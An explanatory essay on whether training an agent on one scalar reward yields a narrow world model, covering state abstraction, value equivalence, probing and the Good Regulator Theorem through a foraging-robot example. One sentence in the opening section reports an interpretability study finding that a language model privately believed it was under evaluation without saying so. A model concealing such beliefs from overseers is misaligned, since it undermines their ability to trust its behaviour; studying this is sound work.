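# Does training on a single objective give an agent a narrow world model?

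## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. However complicated the environment, the algorithm tries to increase a single number, called a *scalar objective*. Researchers disagree about how much an agent must learn about the world to score well, and about how much it actually learns.

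The narrow claim is that an agent that optimises one performance function ends up with representations limited to what that function requires. A fact that never changes which action earns the most reward cannot raise the score, so training doesn't push the agent to represent it. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its sensors may pick up the colour of buildings, but a good representation would leave this out because it is irrelevant to navigation. They consider this desirable because surplus detail slows learning. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) also treats a minimal representation as the goal.

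The rival claim is that several goals, several bodily needs, scarce resources or a rich enough environment force an agent to form a broader world model. (A *need* is an internal variable, such as hydration, that an agent must keep within bounds.) For example, a car that only has to avoid collisions has no use for the colour of buildings until it must also find the yellow house on the corner. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for agents that succeed at many multi-step goals. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) derives conditions under which training on many tasks recovers the hidden variables behind the data. A few goals may be enough, since *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes an accurate model extracted from a simulated arm after training on just four.

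"A single objective" is ambiguous, though, so the two claims can be about different things. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, points out that every conventional training objective is a scalar, but the number of independent targets the designer has combined into it varies.

The question matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their designers intend, because an agent may never represent the things its designers care about, and then it can hardly look after them. Overseers may also want to read an agent's picture of its situation directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers this more urgent now that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues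 (2026) turned the internal activity of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found cases where the model believed, but did not say, that it was under evaluation.

### A robot in a field

A toy example helps to distinguish the terms. A foraging robot works a field of patches, each with four yes-or-no features: whether it holds food, holds water, offers shelter, and has red rocks rather than grey ones. There are therefore 16 kinds of patch. On each patch the robot can gather, wait or drive on.

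The standard mathematical frame for such a problem is the *Markov decision process*, which Echchahed and Castro set out in five parts:

- The *states* are the ways the world can be. In the simplest version of the field, the state is just the kind of patch under the robot's wheels, so there are 16.
- The *actions* are the three things the robot can do.
- The *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For driving on, that is a table of 16 × 16 = 256 numbers.
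- The *reward* R(s, a) follows each action: say 1 for gathering on a patch with food, and 0 otherwise.
- The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the present state and action settle the odds of what comes next. How the robot got there adds nothing.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from time t onward:

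G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, a unit of food gathered two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The *value function* V^π(s) is the average return from state s under policy π, and the *action-value function* Q^π(s, a) is the same average when the agent takes action a first and then follows π.

A value function can leave out features that don't help predict reward. For a robot whose reward depends only on food, two patches that differ only in rock colour have the same value and the same best action, as long as the colour gives no clue to where food lies. If red rocks tended to occur next to good foraging ground, their colour would matter. The features an agent needs to represent therefore depend on its environment as well as its objective.

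Real agents rarely see the whole state. If the water lies underground and the robot's camera shows only the surface, the robot receives an *observation* rather than the state, and the problem is *partially observable*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy for this case as a function of the history, which is all the observations and actions so far. A robot that found wet soil ten patches ago must keep that fact in some internal memory to act on it later. Even a single, simple objective can therefore require more of an agent that sees only part of the state.

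*Regret* is how far an agent's success falls short of the best achievable. Richens and colleagues use a similar measure, a failure rate δ, for *goal-conditioned agents*, which take a goal as an input and act on it. A researcher can therefore test one such agent on many goals. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal in a given set, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy. For example, if the best policy finds water with probability 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.2 finds it with probability at least 0.72.

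### Two things called a world model

Zhu says the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous. Some of the disagreement over narrowness is about what the term means, and two senses of it matter most.

A *state representation* is what an agent's internal activity encodes about the current state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model only in this sense. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a real living room, the network's input is a camera image, and the world model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan, which is enough to determine how the robot moves. The definition does not require the network to predict what would happen if the robot turned left.

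A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. Richens and colleagues use "world model" only in this sense, and they count any estimate of P(s′ | s, a) with a bounded error as a world model.

An agent can represent its current state well without being able to predict what follows, or the reverse. The foraging robot might register all four features of the patch it stands on but be unable to predict where driving on would take it. Or it might have an excellent table of which kinds of patch follow which, but be unable to tell which kind it is on because there is mud on its camera. An agent with both abilities can still combine them badly. Vakalis notes that a state can contain a variable the task needs while the learned transition updates that variable incorrectly.

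Neither sort of world model has to be complete. Zhu describes a model as capturing selected properties that suit its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere captures what affects the forecast. Every world model is therefore narrow to some degree, and the question is which distinctions it keeps. The usual standard for state representations is *task sufficiency*: a task-sufficient representation keeps every distinction needed to act optimally on a given task, and possibly nothing else. The corresponding standard for transition models is *value equivalence*. Two models are value-equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they give the same value calculations. For example, a model that predicts rock colour at random is value-equivalent to the true model if the policies and value functions in the set ignore colour.

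### Three ways of being narrow

The *breadth* of a world model is how many features of the world, and how many of its possible situations, the model represents correctly. A model can lack breadth in quite different ways, and we can infer little about the others from evidence of one.

The plainest is a missing feature. A robot trained on food alone might have no internal trace of rock colour, on any patch, ever.

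Situations missing from training are harder to notice. Suppose that water and shelter never occur together in the training field, so the robot meets only 12 of the 16 kinds of patch. Its representation may get all four features right on those 12 but go wrong on the other four, which have both water and shelter. Li and colleagues call a model that holds only for some states of the world a *local* world model. Their example is a language model tuned on descriptions of one constrained domain. Its internal activity tracked the state of that domain, but there was no evidence that it tracked anything similar elsewhere. They speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

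A transition model can also be wrong about behaviour outside what the agent was trained to do. Suppose the trained robot always gathers and drives on. Its model may be right about both actions but quite wrong about waiting, perhaps because food regrows while a robot stays put and this one never has. The model isn't missing any feature, and the robot has met all 16 kinds of patch. The error shows up only when something changes the policy, such as a new goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows for a related gap, because an agent that is less than perfectly competent needs a good model only of the more common transitions and can have large relative errors on rare ones.

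The remedies also differ. Training in a more varied field would cover the missing situations, and some exploration would teach the robot about waiting. But neither would necessarily lead the robot to model rock colour if its score never depends on it.

### Required, encoded, used

An objective *requires* an agent to draw certain distinctions to reach a given score. These depend on the task, and one can often work them out on paper before training anything. What an agent *encodes* depends on the particular network and training run, and can differ from what the objective requires. A network may encode more than it needs because the information was in the input and nothing removed it. It may also encode less than it needs and score below the best achievable.

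The requirement also does not always determine the form of the representation. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained near-identical networks on the same maze with two standard algorithms. Both networks solved the maze, but one came to group places that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, while the other grouped places that called for the same move.

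Vakalis divides the path from task to representation into three finer steps: whether any training signal can identify the variable, whether the variable then becomes readable in the trained state, and, if several routes could carry it (such as the current image or a memory of earlier ones), which of them does. A variable can pass the first step and fail the second. In one of Vakalis's environments, the training data contained enough information to work out a hidden coefficient, but the coefficient was absent from every part of the network's state that Vakalis tested. Tracking it lowers the training loss, the error that training minimizes, by only about 0.3%.

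An agent may encode information without using it. The robot may encode shelter well but never act differently because of it. To show that an agent uses the information, a researcher has to change what is encoded and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

### Probes, and why a readable feature need not be used

Researchers commonly test what a network encodes with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a known feature from the network's internal activity. To look for water in a robot trained to find food, a researcher would drive it over a few thousand patches, record the activations at one layer (the numbers its internal units take) and label each record by whether the patch held water. The researcher would then fit a linear probe, choosing weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label from the activations h, without changing the robot's own network. Finally,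 the researcher would score the probe on patches that weren't used to fit it.

High probe accuracy suggests that the network encodes the information, but it can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. For example, a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. The standard precaution is a control task, which means training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from the real one. If a probe scored 90% on water and 85% on random labels, we couldn't tell whether the network encoded water at all. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

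Li and colleagues also check whether an equally simple probe can read the feature directly from the input. If it can, finding the feature inside the network reveals little about what the network learned. For example, rock colour is visible in the pixels of a camera image, so a probe might well recover it from the network of a robot that has no use for it. A careless reader would take that result as a refutation of the narrow claim.

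The main weakness of probes is that later stages of a network may not use what a probe can read at an earlier one. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this in a small, clean case. They trained an image network to count simple shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy, and then examined each layer with probes and with *activation patching*, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the final layers, probes read the count from the parts of the image containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same parts, but a swap there could change an answer of one to two, so probes can also miss information that the network uses.

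*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap. Removing internal features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing an equal number used only by the probe.

Removal can also target the direction w in activation space along which the probe reads water. Replacing the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w erases that reading. If the robot then starts missing water it used to find, it was probably relying on that information, though erasure can damage neighbouring information too. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the robot may be using a second copy stored elsewhere. Editing tends to be more persuasive than removal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers altered the board position inside a network trained only on sequences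 of Othello moves, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

All of these methods, as described, concern the present state. For transition models, Richens and colleagues instead infer the probabilities from an agent's choices between goals, without examining the network's internals. This shows that the policy contains the information, but the choices alone are not enough to tell whether the agent consults anything like a table of probabilities when it acts.

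## What a single reward function requires an agent to know

Before training anything, a researcher can ask which situations an agent could confuse without losing reward. A *state abstraction* is a rule that groups states and treats each group as a single state. For example, if the foraging robot registered only whether a patch has food, its 16 kinds of patch would become two. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) applies the same idea to neural networks, treating a network's internal features as the abstraction and its remaining layers as a calculation of value from those features.

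### Which states an agent may merge

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five abstractions, which differ in what two states must have in common before an agent may merge them. The loosest merges states that share an optimal action. A slightly stricter one also requires that action to have the same value in both states. Stricter still is to require every action to have the same value, assuming the agent behaves optimally afterwards. At the strict end is *bisimulation*, which merges two states only if each action brings the same immediate reward and the same chance of moving to each group. (The remaining abstraction requires equal action values under every policy, and falls just short of bisimulation in strictness.)

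In a simple enough field, all of these rules give the same result. Suppose driving on leads to each of the 16 kinds of patch with equal probability, gathering uses up the food, and waiting changes nothing. A robot rewarded only for food can then ignore water, shelter and rock colour, even under bisimulation, because none of them affects the reward or the chance of finding food next.

The rules come apart once the features are connected. Suppose instead that:

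- driving on from red rocks leads to food with probability 0.8, and from grey rocks with probability 0.4;
- food regrows with probability 0.1 if the robot waits on a wet patch that has none, and never regrows on a dry one;
- driving on from a sheltered patch leads to water with probability 0.8, and from an exposed patch with probability 0.2.

The reward is still for food alone, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to gather where there is food and drive on where there isn't. But different rules now let the robot drop different features:

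| States must share | Features the robot needs | Features it may drop | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal action | food | water, shelter, rock colour | 2 |
| Optimal action and its value | food, rock colour | water, shelter | 4 |
| All optimal action values | food, rock colour, water | shelter | 6 |
| Rewards and dynamics | all four | none | 16 |

Rock colour changes how much reward the robot can expect, but never which action is best. A patch without food is worth 3.62 if its rocks are red and 3.39 if they are grey. Water affects only the value of waiting, which is never the best action. On a red patch without food, waiting is worth 3.32 if the ground is wet and 3.26 if it is dry, while driving on is worth 3.62. Shelter changes no optimal action value, because it affects only the odds of finding water on the next patch, and an optimal robot gains nothing from water. Bisimulation still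 keeps shelter, because shelter affects the odds of moving from one group to another.

So even with the reward fixed, the robot may need to know as few as one feature or as many as all four, depending on what it has to do with the knowledge. To carry out the best policy, it only needs to detect food.

An agent may need to know more to find an optimal policy than to follow one. Walsh, Li and Littman restate the main results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. If an agent plans with merged states, every abstraction guarantees a policy that is optimal in the original problem, except the loosest, which merges states that share an optimal action. Those states may have very different values, so a planner that merges them can misjudge the actions leading to them. *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, can go wrong in the same way.

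Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose states have four features: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, or give up some reward to raise the colour or the counter. Raising the colour loses more reward the higher the colour already is, so colour affects action values, but not the best action or its value. An abstraction that preserves all action values therefore keeps colour and both coordinates, and one that preserves the best action and its value keeps only the coordinates. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action but not its value, but an agent that plans with only that coordinate ends up with a suboptimal policy. A trained agent might therefore represent things its finished policy does not need, because it needed them to find the policy.

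### Which models give the right values

Abstraction concerns the state representation. The matching question for a transition model is how wrong the model can be without spoiling the agent's calculations. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer it using the *Bellman operator*, which is the one-step calculation at the heart of most planning methods:

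T_π[v](s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here v is any function that assigns a number to each state. The operator adds the expected reward for one step from s under policy π to the discounted average of v over the states that might come next.

Replacing R and P with a model's own estimates gives the model's version of the operator, T̃_π. Value equivalence, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, then means that

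T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

For example, suppose v is 10 on patches with food and 0 elsewhere, and the policy always drives on. From a red patch, the true answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Any model with the right probability of food also gives 7.2, even if it predicts water on every patch.

For each pair of a policy and a function, the model must satisfy one equation per state. Adding policies or functions adds equations, so the set of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model satisfies every equation, so it stays in the set as long as the agent can represent it.

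Enough Bellman equations rule out every transition model except the true one. When the Bellman operator is applied to a function that is 1 on a single state and 0 everywhere else, under a policy that always takes one particular action, it returns the probability that this action leads to that state, leaving aside the known reward and discount. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole transition table. An agent that had to get every such calculation right could not have a narrow world model.

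### Counting what one value function fixes

Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom is left along the way. If the rewards are known, the *dimension* of the set of acceptable models is the number of transition probabilities that can still vary independently, and it is at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk).

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The number of policies is m, counting only policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state, so m is at most |A|. Five policies that each always take a different one of five actions give m = 5. The number of linearly independent functions is k, so a function made by scaling and adding the others doesn't count. The product mk appears because the model has to handle each function under each policy.

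A world with 20 states and 5 actions has a transition table with 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 entries in 100 rows, one for each state-action pair. Each row must sum to one, which leaves 19 free numbers per row, or 1,900 in all. If the model must also be right about one non-constant value function, with all five actions covered, the formula gives 20 × (100 − 5) = 1,900, as though this requirement had no effect.

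The reason is that the bound leaves out the constraint that probabilities sum to one. That constraint is the same as requiring the model to be right about a constant function, so we can count the constant function as one of the k. With k = 2, the bound becomes 20 × (100 − 10) = 1,800. One non-constant value function therefore fixes one number for each state-action pair, or 100 of the 1,900 free numbers. Fixing them all would take 19 independent non-constant functions. If the model only had to be right about the actions of a single deterministic policy, one function would fix just 20.

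Each equation fixes an average, so an action that always leads to a state worth 5 is interchangeable with one that leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0. A model can therefore be wrong even about whether the world is random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that a deterministic model can be enough for correct one-step decisions in a random environment, although random models did better in some of its experiments.

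The count changes if the world is known to be deterministic, because each action in each state then has only one successor. If all 20 states are worth different amounts, the exact value of an action reveals which state it leads to. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* proves that in a finite deterministic world, exact action values for a single generic reward determine the entire transition function. "Generic" rules out ties between state values, which are common in practice. In a maze with one rewarded goal, for example, all squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so an action's value reveals how far the next square is from the goal but not which square it is. In a random world, one reward is not enough for this guarantee, and the paper's theorem instead requires goals that span the state space.

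A single reward function can require an agent to know everything about its world or very little, depending on how random the world is and how many states are tied in value.

### Planning uses more than one function

The figure of 100 is for one function, but an agent that plans for one reward usually needs a model that is accurate for several. *Value iteration*, a basic planning method, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, choosing the best action each time. Each pass produces a new function, and the model must be accurate for each one for the planner to behave exactly as it would with the true model.

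In the field with connected features, suppose the robot starts by guessing that every patch is worth 0. After one pass, patches with food are worth 1 and the rest 0. After two, a patch without food is worth 0.72 if its rocks are red and 0.36 if they are grey, so the values depend on rock colour even though the reward doesn't. They never depend on water or shelter. Every function in the sequence is therefore a combination of four basic functions of food and colour, one of which is the constant. The field has 16 states and 3 actions, so its transition table has 15 × 16 × 3 = 720 free numbers. Planning for food fixes at most 3 × 48 = 144 of them, one for each of the three non-constant functions in each of the 48 state-action pairs. That is more than a single function would fix, but it leaves at least four-fifths of the table undetermined.

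Grimm and colleagues think an agent with limited capacity should use this freedom, and give a three-state example. Entering state 1 gives a reward of 1, and every action in states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1. States 2 and 3 therefore always have the same value, and all that matters is how likely each action is to keep the agent in state 1. Action *a* keeps it there with probability 0.6 and action *b* with probability 0.4, so *a* is better.

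Now suppose the agent's model is too crude to represent *a* correctly, because it must give staying in state 1 the same probability as moving to state 3. If the agent fits this model to predict transitions as accurately as possible, it estimates a 0.3 chance of staying in state 1 under *a* and 0.4 under *b*, and picks the wrong action. If it fits the model to value equivalence, it estimates 0.5 for *a* and picks the right action, even though the model then gives *a* no chance of leading to state 2, when the true probability is 0.4.

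The paper's experiments on two small grid problems showed the same pattern. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, and the advantage was especially large when the models had little capacity.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement further. A model is *properly value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each policy its true value function. The model no longer has to be correct for the intermediate functions that a planner computes, and it has to be correct for each value function only under that function's own policy. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set contains every possible policy. All of these models are good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in any of them is optimal in the real environment.

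One of these models, of a grid divided into four rooms, had the agent making diagonal moves that the real grid didn't allow. Its errors cancelled out, so every policy still had its correct value. Someone could therefore rely on the model to predict how much reward the agent could get, but not where it would be in three steps.

But the guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every deterministic policy, and with 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. If even one is left out, it might be the only optimal policy, and the model might undervalue it. Practical systems meet a much weaker condition. For instance, Grimm and colleagues (2021) interpret the game-playing system MuZero as matching values only for its current policy.

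### How much an optimal policy reveals

An agent can have a good policy, a table listing one action for each state, without calculating values. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much information such a table contains about the world.

Imagine an observer who knows the agent's reward function but has no idea how its environment works, and so treats every possible transition table as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. The *mutual information* between environment and policy is the average amount by which this reduces the observer's uncertainty. With n states and m actions (m no longer counts policies), it is exactly

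n log₂ m bits,

for any reward function that isn't the same in every state. It makes no difference whether the agent maximises discounted reward, total reward over a fixed period or average reward.

The proof divides up the space of possible environments. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, since each of the n states can have any of m actions. The first step is to show that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. The difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For any two policies, Harwood and colleagues construct an environment in which one beats the other, so the difference is not zero everywhere, and the environments where the two tie take up no volume.

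The second step is a symmetry argument. Suppose policy A is optimal in some environment, and B is any other policy. In each state where A and B choose different actions, we swap the effects of those two actions. B moves through the altered environment exactly as A moved through the original one, so B is optimal there. Repeating the swap restores the original environment, and swapping doesn't change volumes. The environments where A is optimal therefore have the same total volume as those where B is optimal. This holds for any pair of policies, so the mⁿ policies divide the whole space into equal parts. Learning which part contains the true environment gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

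With two states and two actions there are four policies, so knowing the optimal one gives 2 bits. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, it gives 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46.4 bits. Recording even one bit about each of the 1,900 free numbers in the transition table would take 1,900 bits. Exact action values can also reveal much more than the optimal policy does. If that world were deterministic, listing the successor for every state and action would take 100 × log₂ 20 ≈ 432 bits, and exact action values without ties would reveal the whole list.

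The figure of 46 bits is the same for any reward that varies between states, whether it singles out one state or ranks all 20. A simpler goal doesn't lower the figure because the 46 bits are an average over random transition tables, which almost never contain anything like an irrelevant rock colour. Each state has its own transition probabilities, so the agent has to work out the best action in each one separately. Real environments are far more regular, so an observer may learn less from a policy in one of them.

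Harwood and colleagues also show that learning which of N sets contains the environment gives an observer at most log₂ N bits, whatever the observer believed beforehand. There are mⁿ deterministic policies, so the observer can learn at most n log₂ m bits about the environment from any one of them.

The same reasoning applies to several goals. An agent with k goals has up to k optimal policies, and there are at most (mⁿ)ᵏ combinations of them, so the observer can learn at most k × n log₂ m bits from them. In the 20-state world, that is about 464 bits for ten goals. The observer may learn much less if the goals overlap. For example, doubling every reward creates a new reward function with the same optimal policy, so the observer learns nothing more from it.

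The exact figure rests on several assumptions. The agent sees the full state, has no memory, and follows an optimal deterministic policy. The reward depends only on the state, which excludes the foraging robot because it is rewarded for the act of gathering, although the upper limit of 16 × log₂ 3 ≈ 25 bits still applies to it. The observer's initial beliefs must also be symmetric, meaning relabelling the actions would leave them unchanged. An observer who already knew that one action was usually the best would learn less from seeing the agent choose it.

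Full observation is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Ordinary bisimulation also assumes it, and *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that an agent in a partially observable problem has to group histories instead of states.

### The step the narrow claim still needs

These results establish how much an agent could leave out of its world model, but none of them shows that a trained agent will leave it out. A complete model always meets the requirements as well as a minimal one. A robot that tracks all four features of every patch gathers exactly as much food as one that registers only food, so training on a reward for food favors neither.

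The narrow claim is true only if something makes the agent leave out knowledge it doesn't need, rather than merely allowing it to. Limited capacity could do this, as in the three-state example, where the agent couldn't learn an accurate model and did better by using its capacity on the one probability that mattered. A large network trained on a small task doesn't have this constraint, and only experiments on trained agents can settle whether it discards the extra knowledge anyway.

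## Why an agent that may face many tasks must keep more information

An agent that knows its reward when it decides what to remember can safely ignore whatever that reward doesn't depend on. If it learns its task only later, it can't tell which facts it will need. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) proves that, under four conditions, such an agent must store everything its observations reveal about the state of its world. This result repairs the much older Good Regulator Theorem, which people still cite as proof that intelligent behaviour requires a world model.

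### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that controlling anything well requires building a model. They concluded from this that the brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Their theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which the other two determine: Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

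H(Z) = −Σ_z p(z) log p(z),

as low as possible, or in other words makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose the foraging robot has to keep its battery at a mild temperature, on ground that is hot or cold with equal probability. Cooling on hot ground or heating on cold ground makes the battery mild. If the robot always cools on hot ground, but on cold ground heats 90% of the time and cools the other 10%, the battery is mild 95% of the time and too cold 5% of the time, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.29 bits. If the robot instead always heats on cold ground, the battery is always mild and the entropy is zero.

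The proof shows more generally that a regulator that mixes two actions with different outcomes in the same state can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the more common outcome. An optimal regulator therefore mixes actions only if they lead to the same outcome. It would do equally well using only one of them, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that doesn't do so "unnecessarily complex". The simplest optimal regulator takes one action in each state, so R is a function of S.

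The theorem uses "model" to mean only that function. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest optimal golfer always holds the putter at the same angle, say 63 degrees. The angle is a function of where the hole is, since a constant is a function of anything, but it contains no information about the hole. At the other extreme, Wentworth points out that a regulator could receive S as its input and simply return it. This identity policy also counts as a model, although it requires no inference.

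The theorem also proves less than its title claims in other ways. It doesn't cover good regulators that are unnecessarily complex, as Conant and Ashby acknowledged. It assumes that the regulator sees the whole state. And it equates success with low entropy, but a thermostat that holds a room at exactly 40°C makes the temperature as predictable as one that holds it at 20°C.

### Wentworth's repair

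Wentworth starts by letting the regulator see only an observation X, such as a photograph, which may leave S uncertain. He also replaces low entropy with high expected utility. After observing x, the agent can expect action r to earn

Σ_s P(s | x) u(r, s),

where u is the payoff. The observation affects this sum only through P(s | x), the *posterior*, which is the probability of each state given what the agent has observed. If two photographs give the same posterior, the same actions are best after both. An optimal agent that doesn't vary its actions needlessly therefore behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and thrown the photograph away.

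But "as if" is an important qualification, because a lookup table from photographs to actions could behave in exactly this way without calculating anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a matching result for entropy and stresses that all such theorems concern behaviour and do not determine the regulator's internal structure.

To say something about the inside of the agent, Wentworth makes the information arrive in two rounds:

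1. The agent observes X.
2. It stores a summary M of X, and loses access to X itself.
3. It receives Y, which selects a "game", meaning a rule for how much each action pays in each state.
4. It chooses an action using only M and Y.

The probability of facing each game is the same in every state, so learning Y tells the agent nothing about the state. The games are *rich enough* if, for any two different posteriors the agent might reach, at least one game has no action that is best under both. Wentworth then looks for the smallest summary that still lets the agent play optimally in every game.

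The summary has to distinguish any two observations that lead to different posteriors. Suppose it didn't. Because the games are rich enough, one of them requires different actions after the two observations. In that game, the agent has the same M and Y in both cases, so it must behave the same way and does worse than it could have in at least one of them. If these observations and this game have some chance of occurring, its expected payoff is below the optimum.

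The smallest summary also merges any two observations that lead to the same posterior. In every game, an action's expected payoff depends on the observation only through the posterior, so the same actions are best after both observations. Recording which one occurred would use storage without improving the agent's choices.

M is therefore the same after two observations exactly when the posterior is the same. Wentworth calls the summary *isomorphic* to the posterior, meaning that each value of one corresponds to a single value of the other. *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* states a closely related fact, that one can calculate the posterior from any summary that keeps all the relevant information, so no such summary can contain less information than the posterior.

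For any two different posteriors, however similar, there is a game that separates them, and *Natural Abstraction* (2023) gives a recipe for constructing it. If the posteriors are written as lists of probabilities p and q, the game offers two actions, one paying p/‖p‖ across the states and the other paying q/‖q‖. The first action always has the higher expected payoff under p, and the second under q. For example, if the probabilities of water and no water are (0.8, 0.2) after one photograph and (0.6, 0.4) after another, the expected payoffs of the first and second actions are 0.82 and 0.78 after the first photograph, and 0.68 and 0.72 after the second.

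Wentworth's "model" is a state representation, not a transition model, but S can be any unknown quantity. If S stood for the field's transition probabilities, which a robot might estimate in one season and need in the next, the same proof would show that the robot must store what it had learned about them.

### One job or four

Suppose the robot surveys a patch in the morning and sees whether it has food, water and shelter, and whether its rock is red or grey. The two possibilities for each feature are equally likely, independently of the other features, so all 16 kinds of patch are equally common. The robot then drives away. In the afternoon it receives a job and must decide whether to go back. Going back earns a reward of 1 if the patch has what the job requires and 0 if it doesn't. Staying put earns 0.5.

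If the job is always to fetch food, the robot needs to store only one bit, which records whether there is food. It goes back when there is food and stays put when there isn't, which gives the best possible average payoff, 0.75.

Now suppose the job is equally likely to be fetching food, fetching water, finding shelter or collecting a red rock, and the robot doesn't learn which until the afternoon. Any two of the 16 kinds of patch differ in at least one feature, and one of the jobs depends on that feature. The summary must therefore keep all 16 apart, which takes four bits. The robot that remembers only food still averages 0.75 on food jobs, but it has to guess on the other three and averages 0.5 on them, which makes 0.56 overall.

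Both robots maximise one number, their expected payoff. They need different memories because that number depends on different things for each robot, and they learn what those things are at different times.

The comparison also depends on which facts a summary contains, not just how many. *Natural Abstraction* connects Wentworth's theorem to a result that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. In the *Blackwell order*, one source of information ranks above another if someone with the first could reproduce the second by discarding information or adding noise. Whitmeyer (2023) explains in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* that a higher-ranked source is better for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and maximises expected utility. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that a source at least as good for every possible utility function must rank at least as high. Sometimes neither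 of two summaries is better for every job. For example, a robot that remembers food, water and shelter has three times as much information as one that remembers only rock colour, but it will do worse at collecting red rocks.

### What happens without each condition

Wentworth lists four conditions for the theorem: the agent makes optimal decisions, it must carry information from one round to a later one, storing information uses limited resources, and the later round's game can be any of a rich enough set.

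Optimality is a strict requirement. A robot that remembers everything except rock colour averages about 0.69, or 92% of the best possible score. If only one job in a hundred involved rocks, forgetting their colour would lower its average score by 0.0025. The theorem rules out even that loss, but real training might well leave it uncorrected. Richens and colleagues' theorem on goal-conditioned agents is less strict, since it allows a bounded failure rate.

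The order in which information arrives matters just as much. If the robot learned its job before the morning survey, it could look for the one feature it needed and store a single bit, even if the job changed every day. It would need no memory of the patch at all if the patch stayed in view until the afternoon. The robot would still have to be able to detect all four features, but it would never need to store more than one at a time. A varied set of tasks therefore doesn't force an agent to store a broad picture of its surroundings if it can observe them after learning its task.

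Without a cost of storage, the robot could keep all its photographs. It could still tell the 16 kinds of patch apart, but it wouldn't have to work out what the photographs showed until a job arrived. It could also keep any amount of irrelevant detail, such as the angle of the sun. So the cost of storage explains why the summary contains nothing unnecessary, while the other three conditions explain why it must contain so much. (A hard limit on memory is another matter, because the four features might not fit.)

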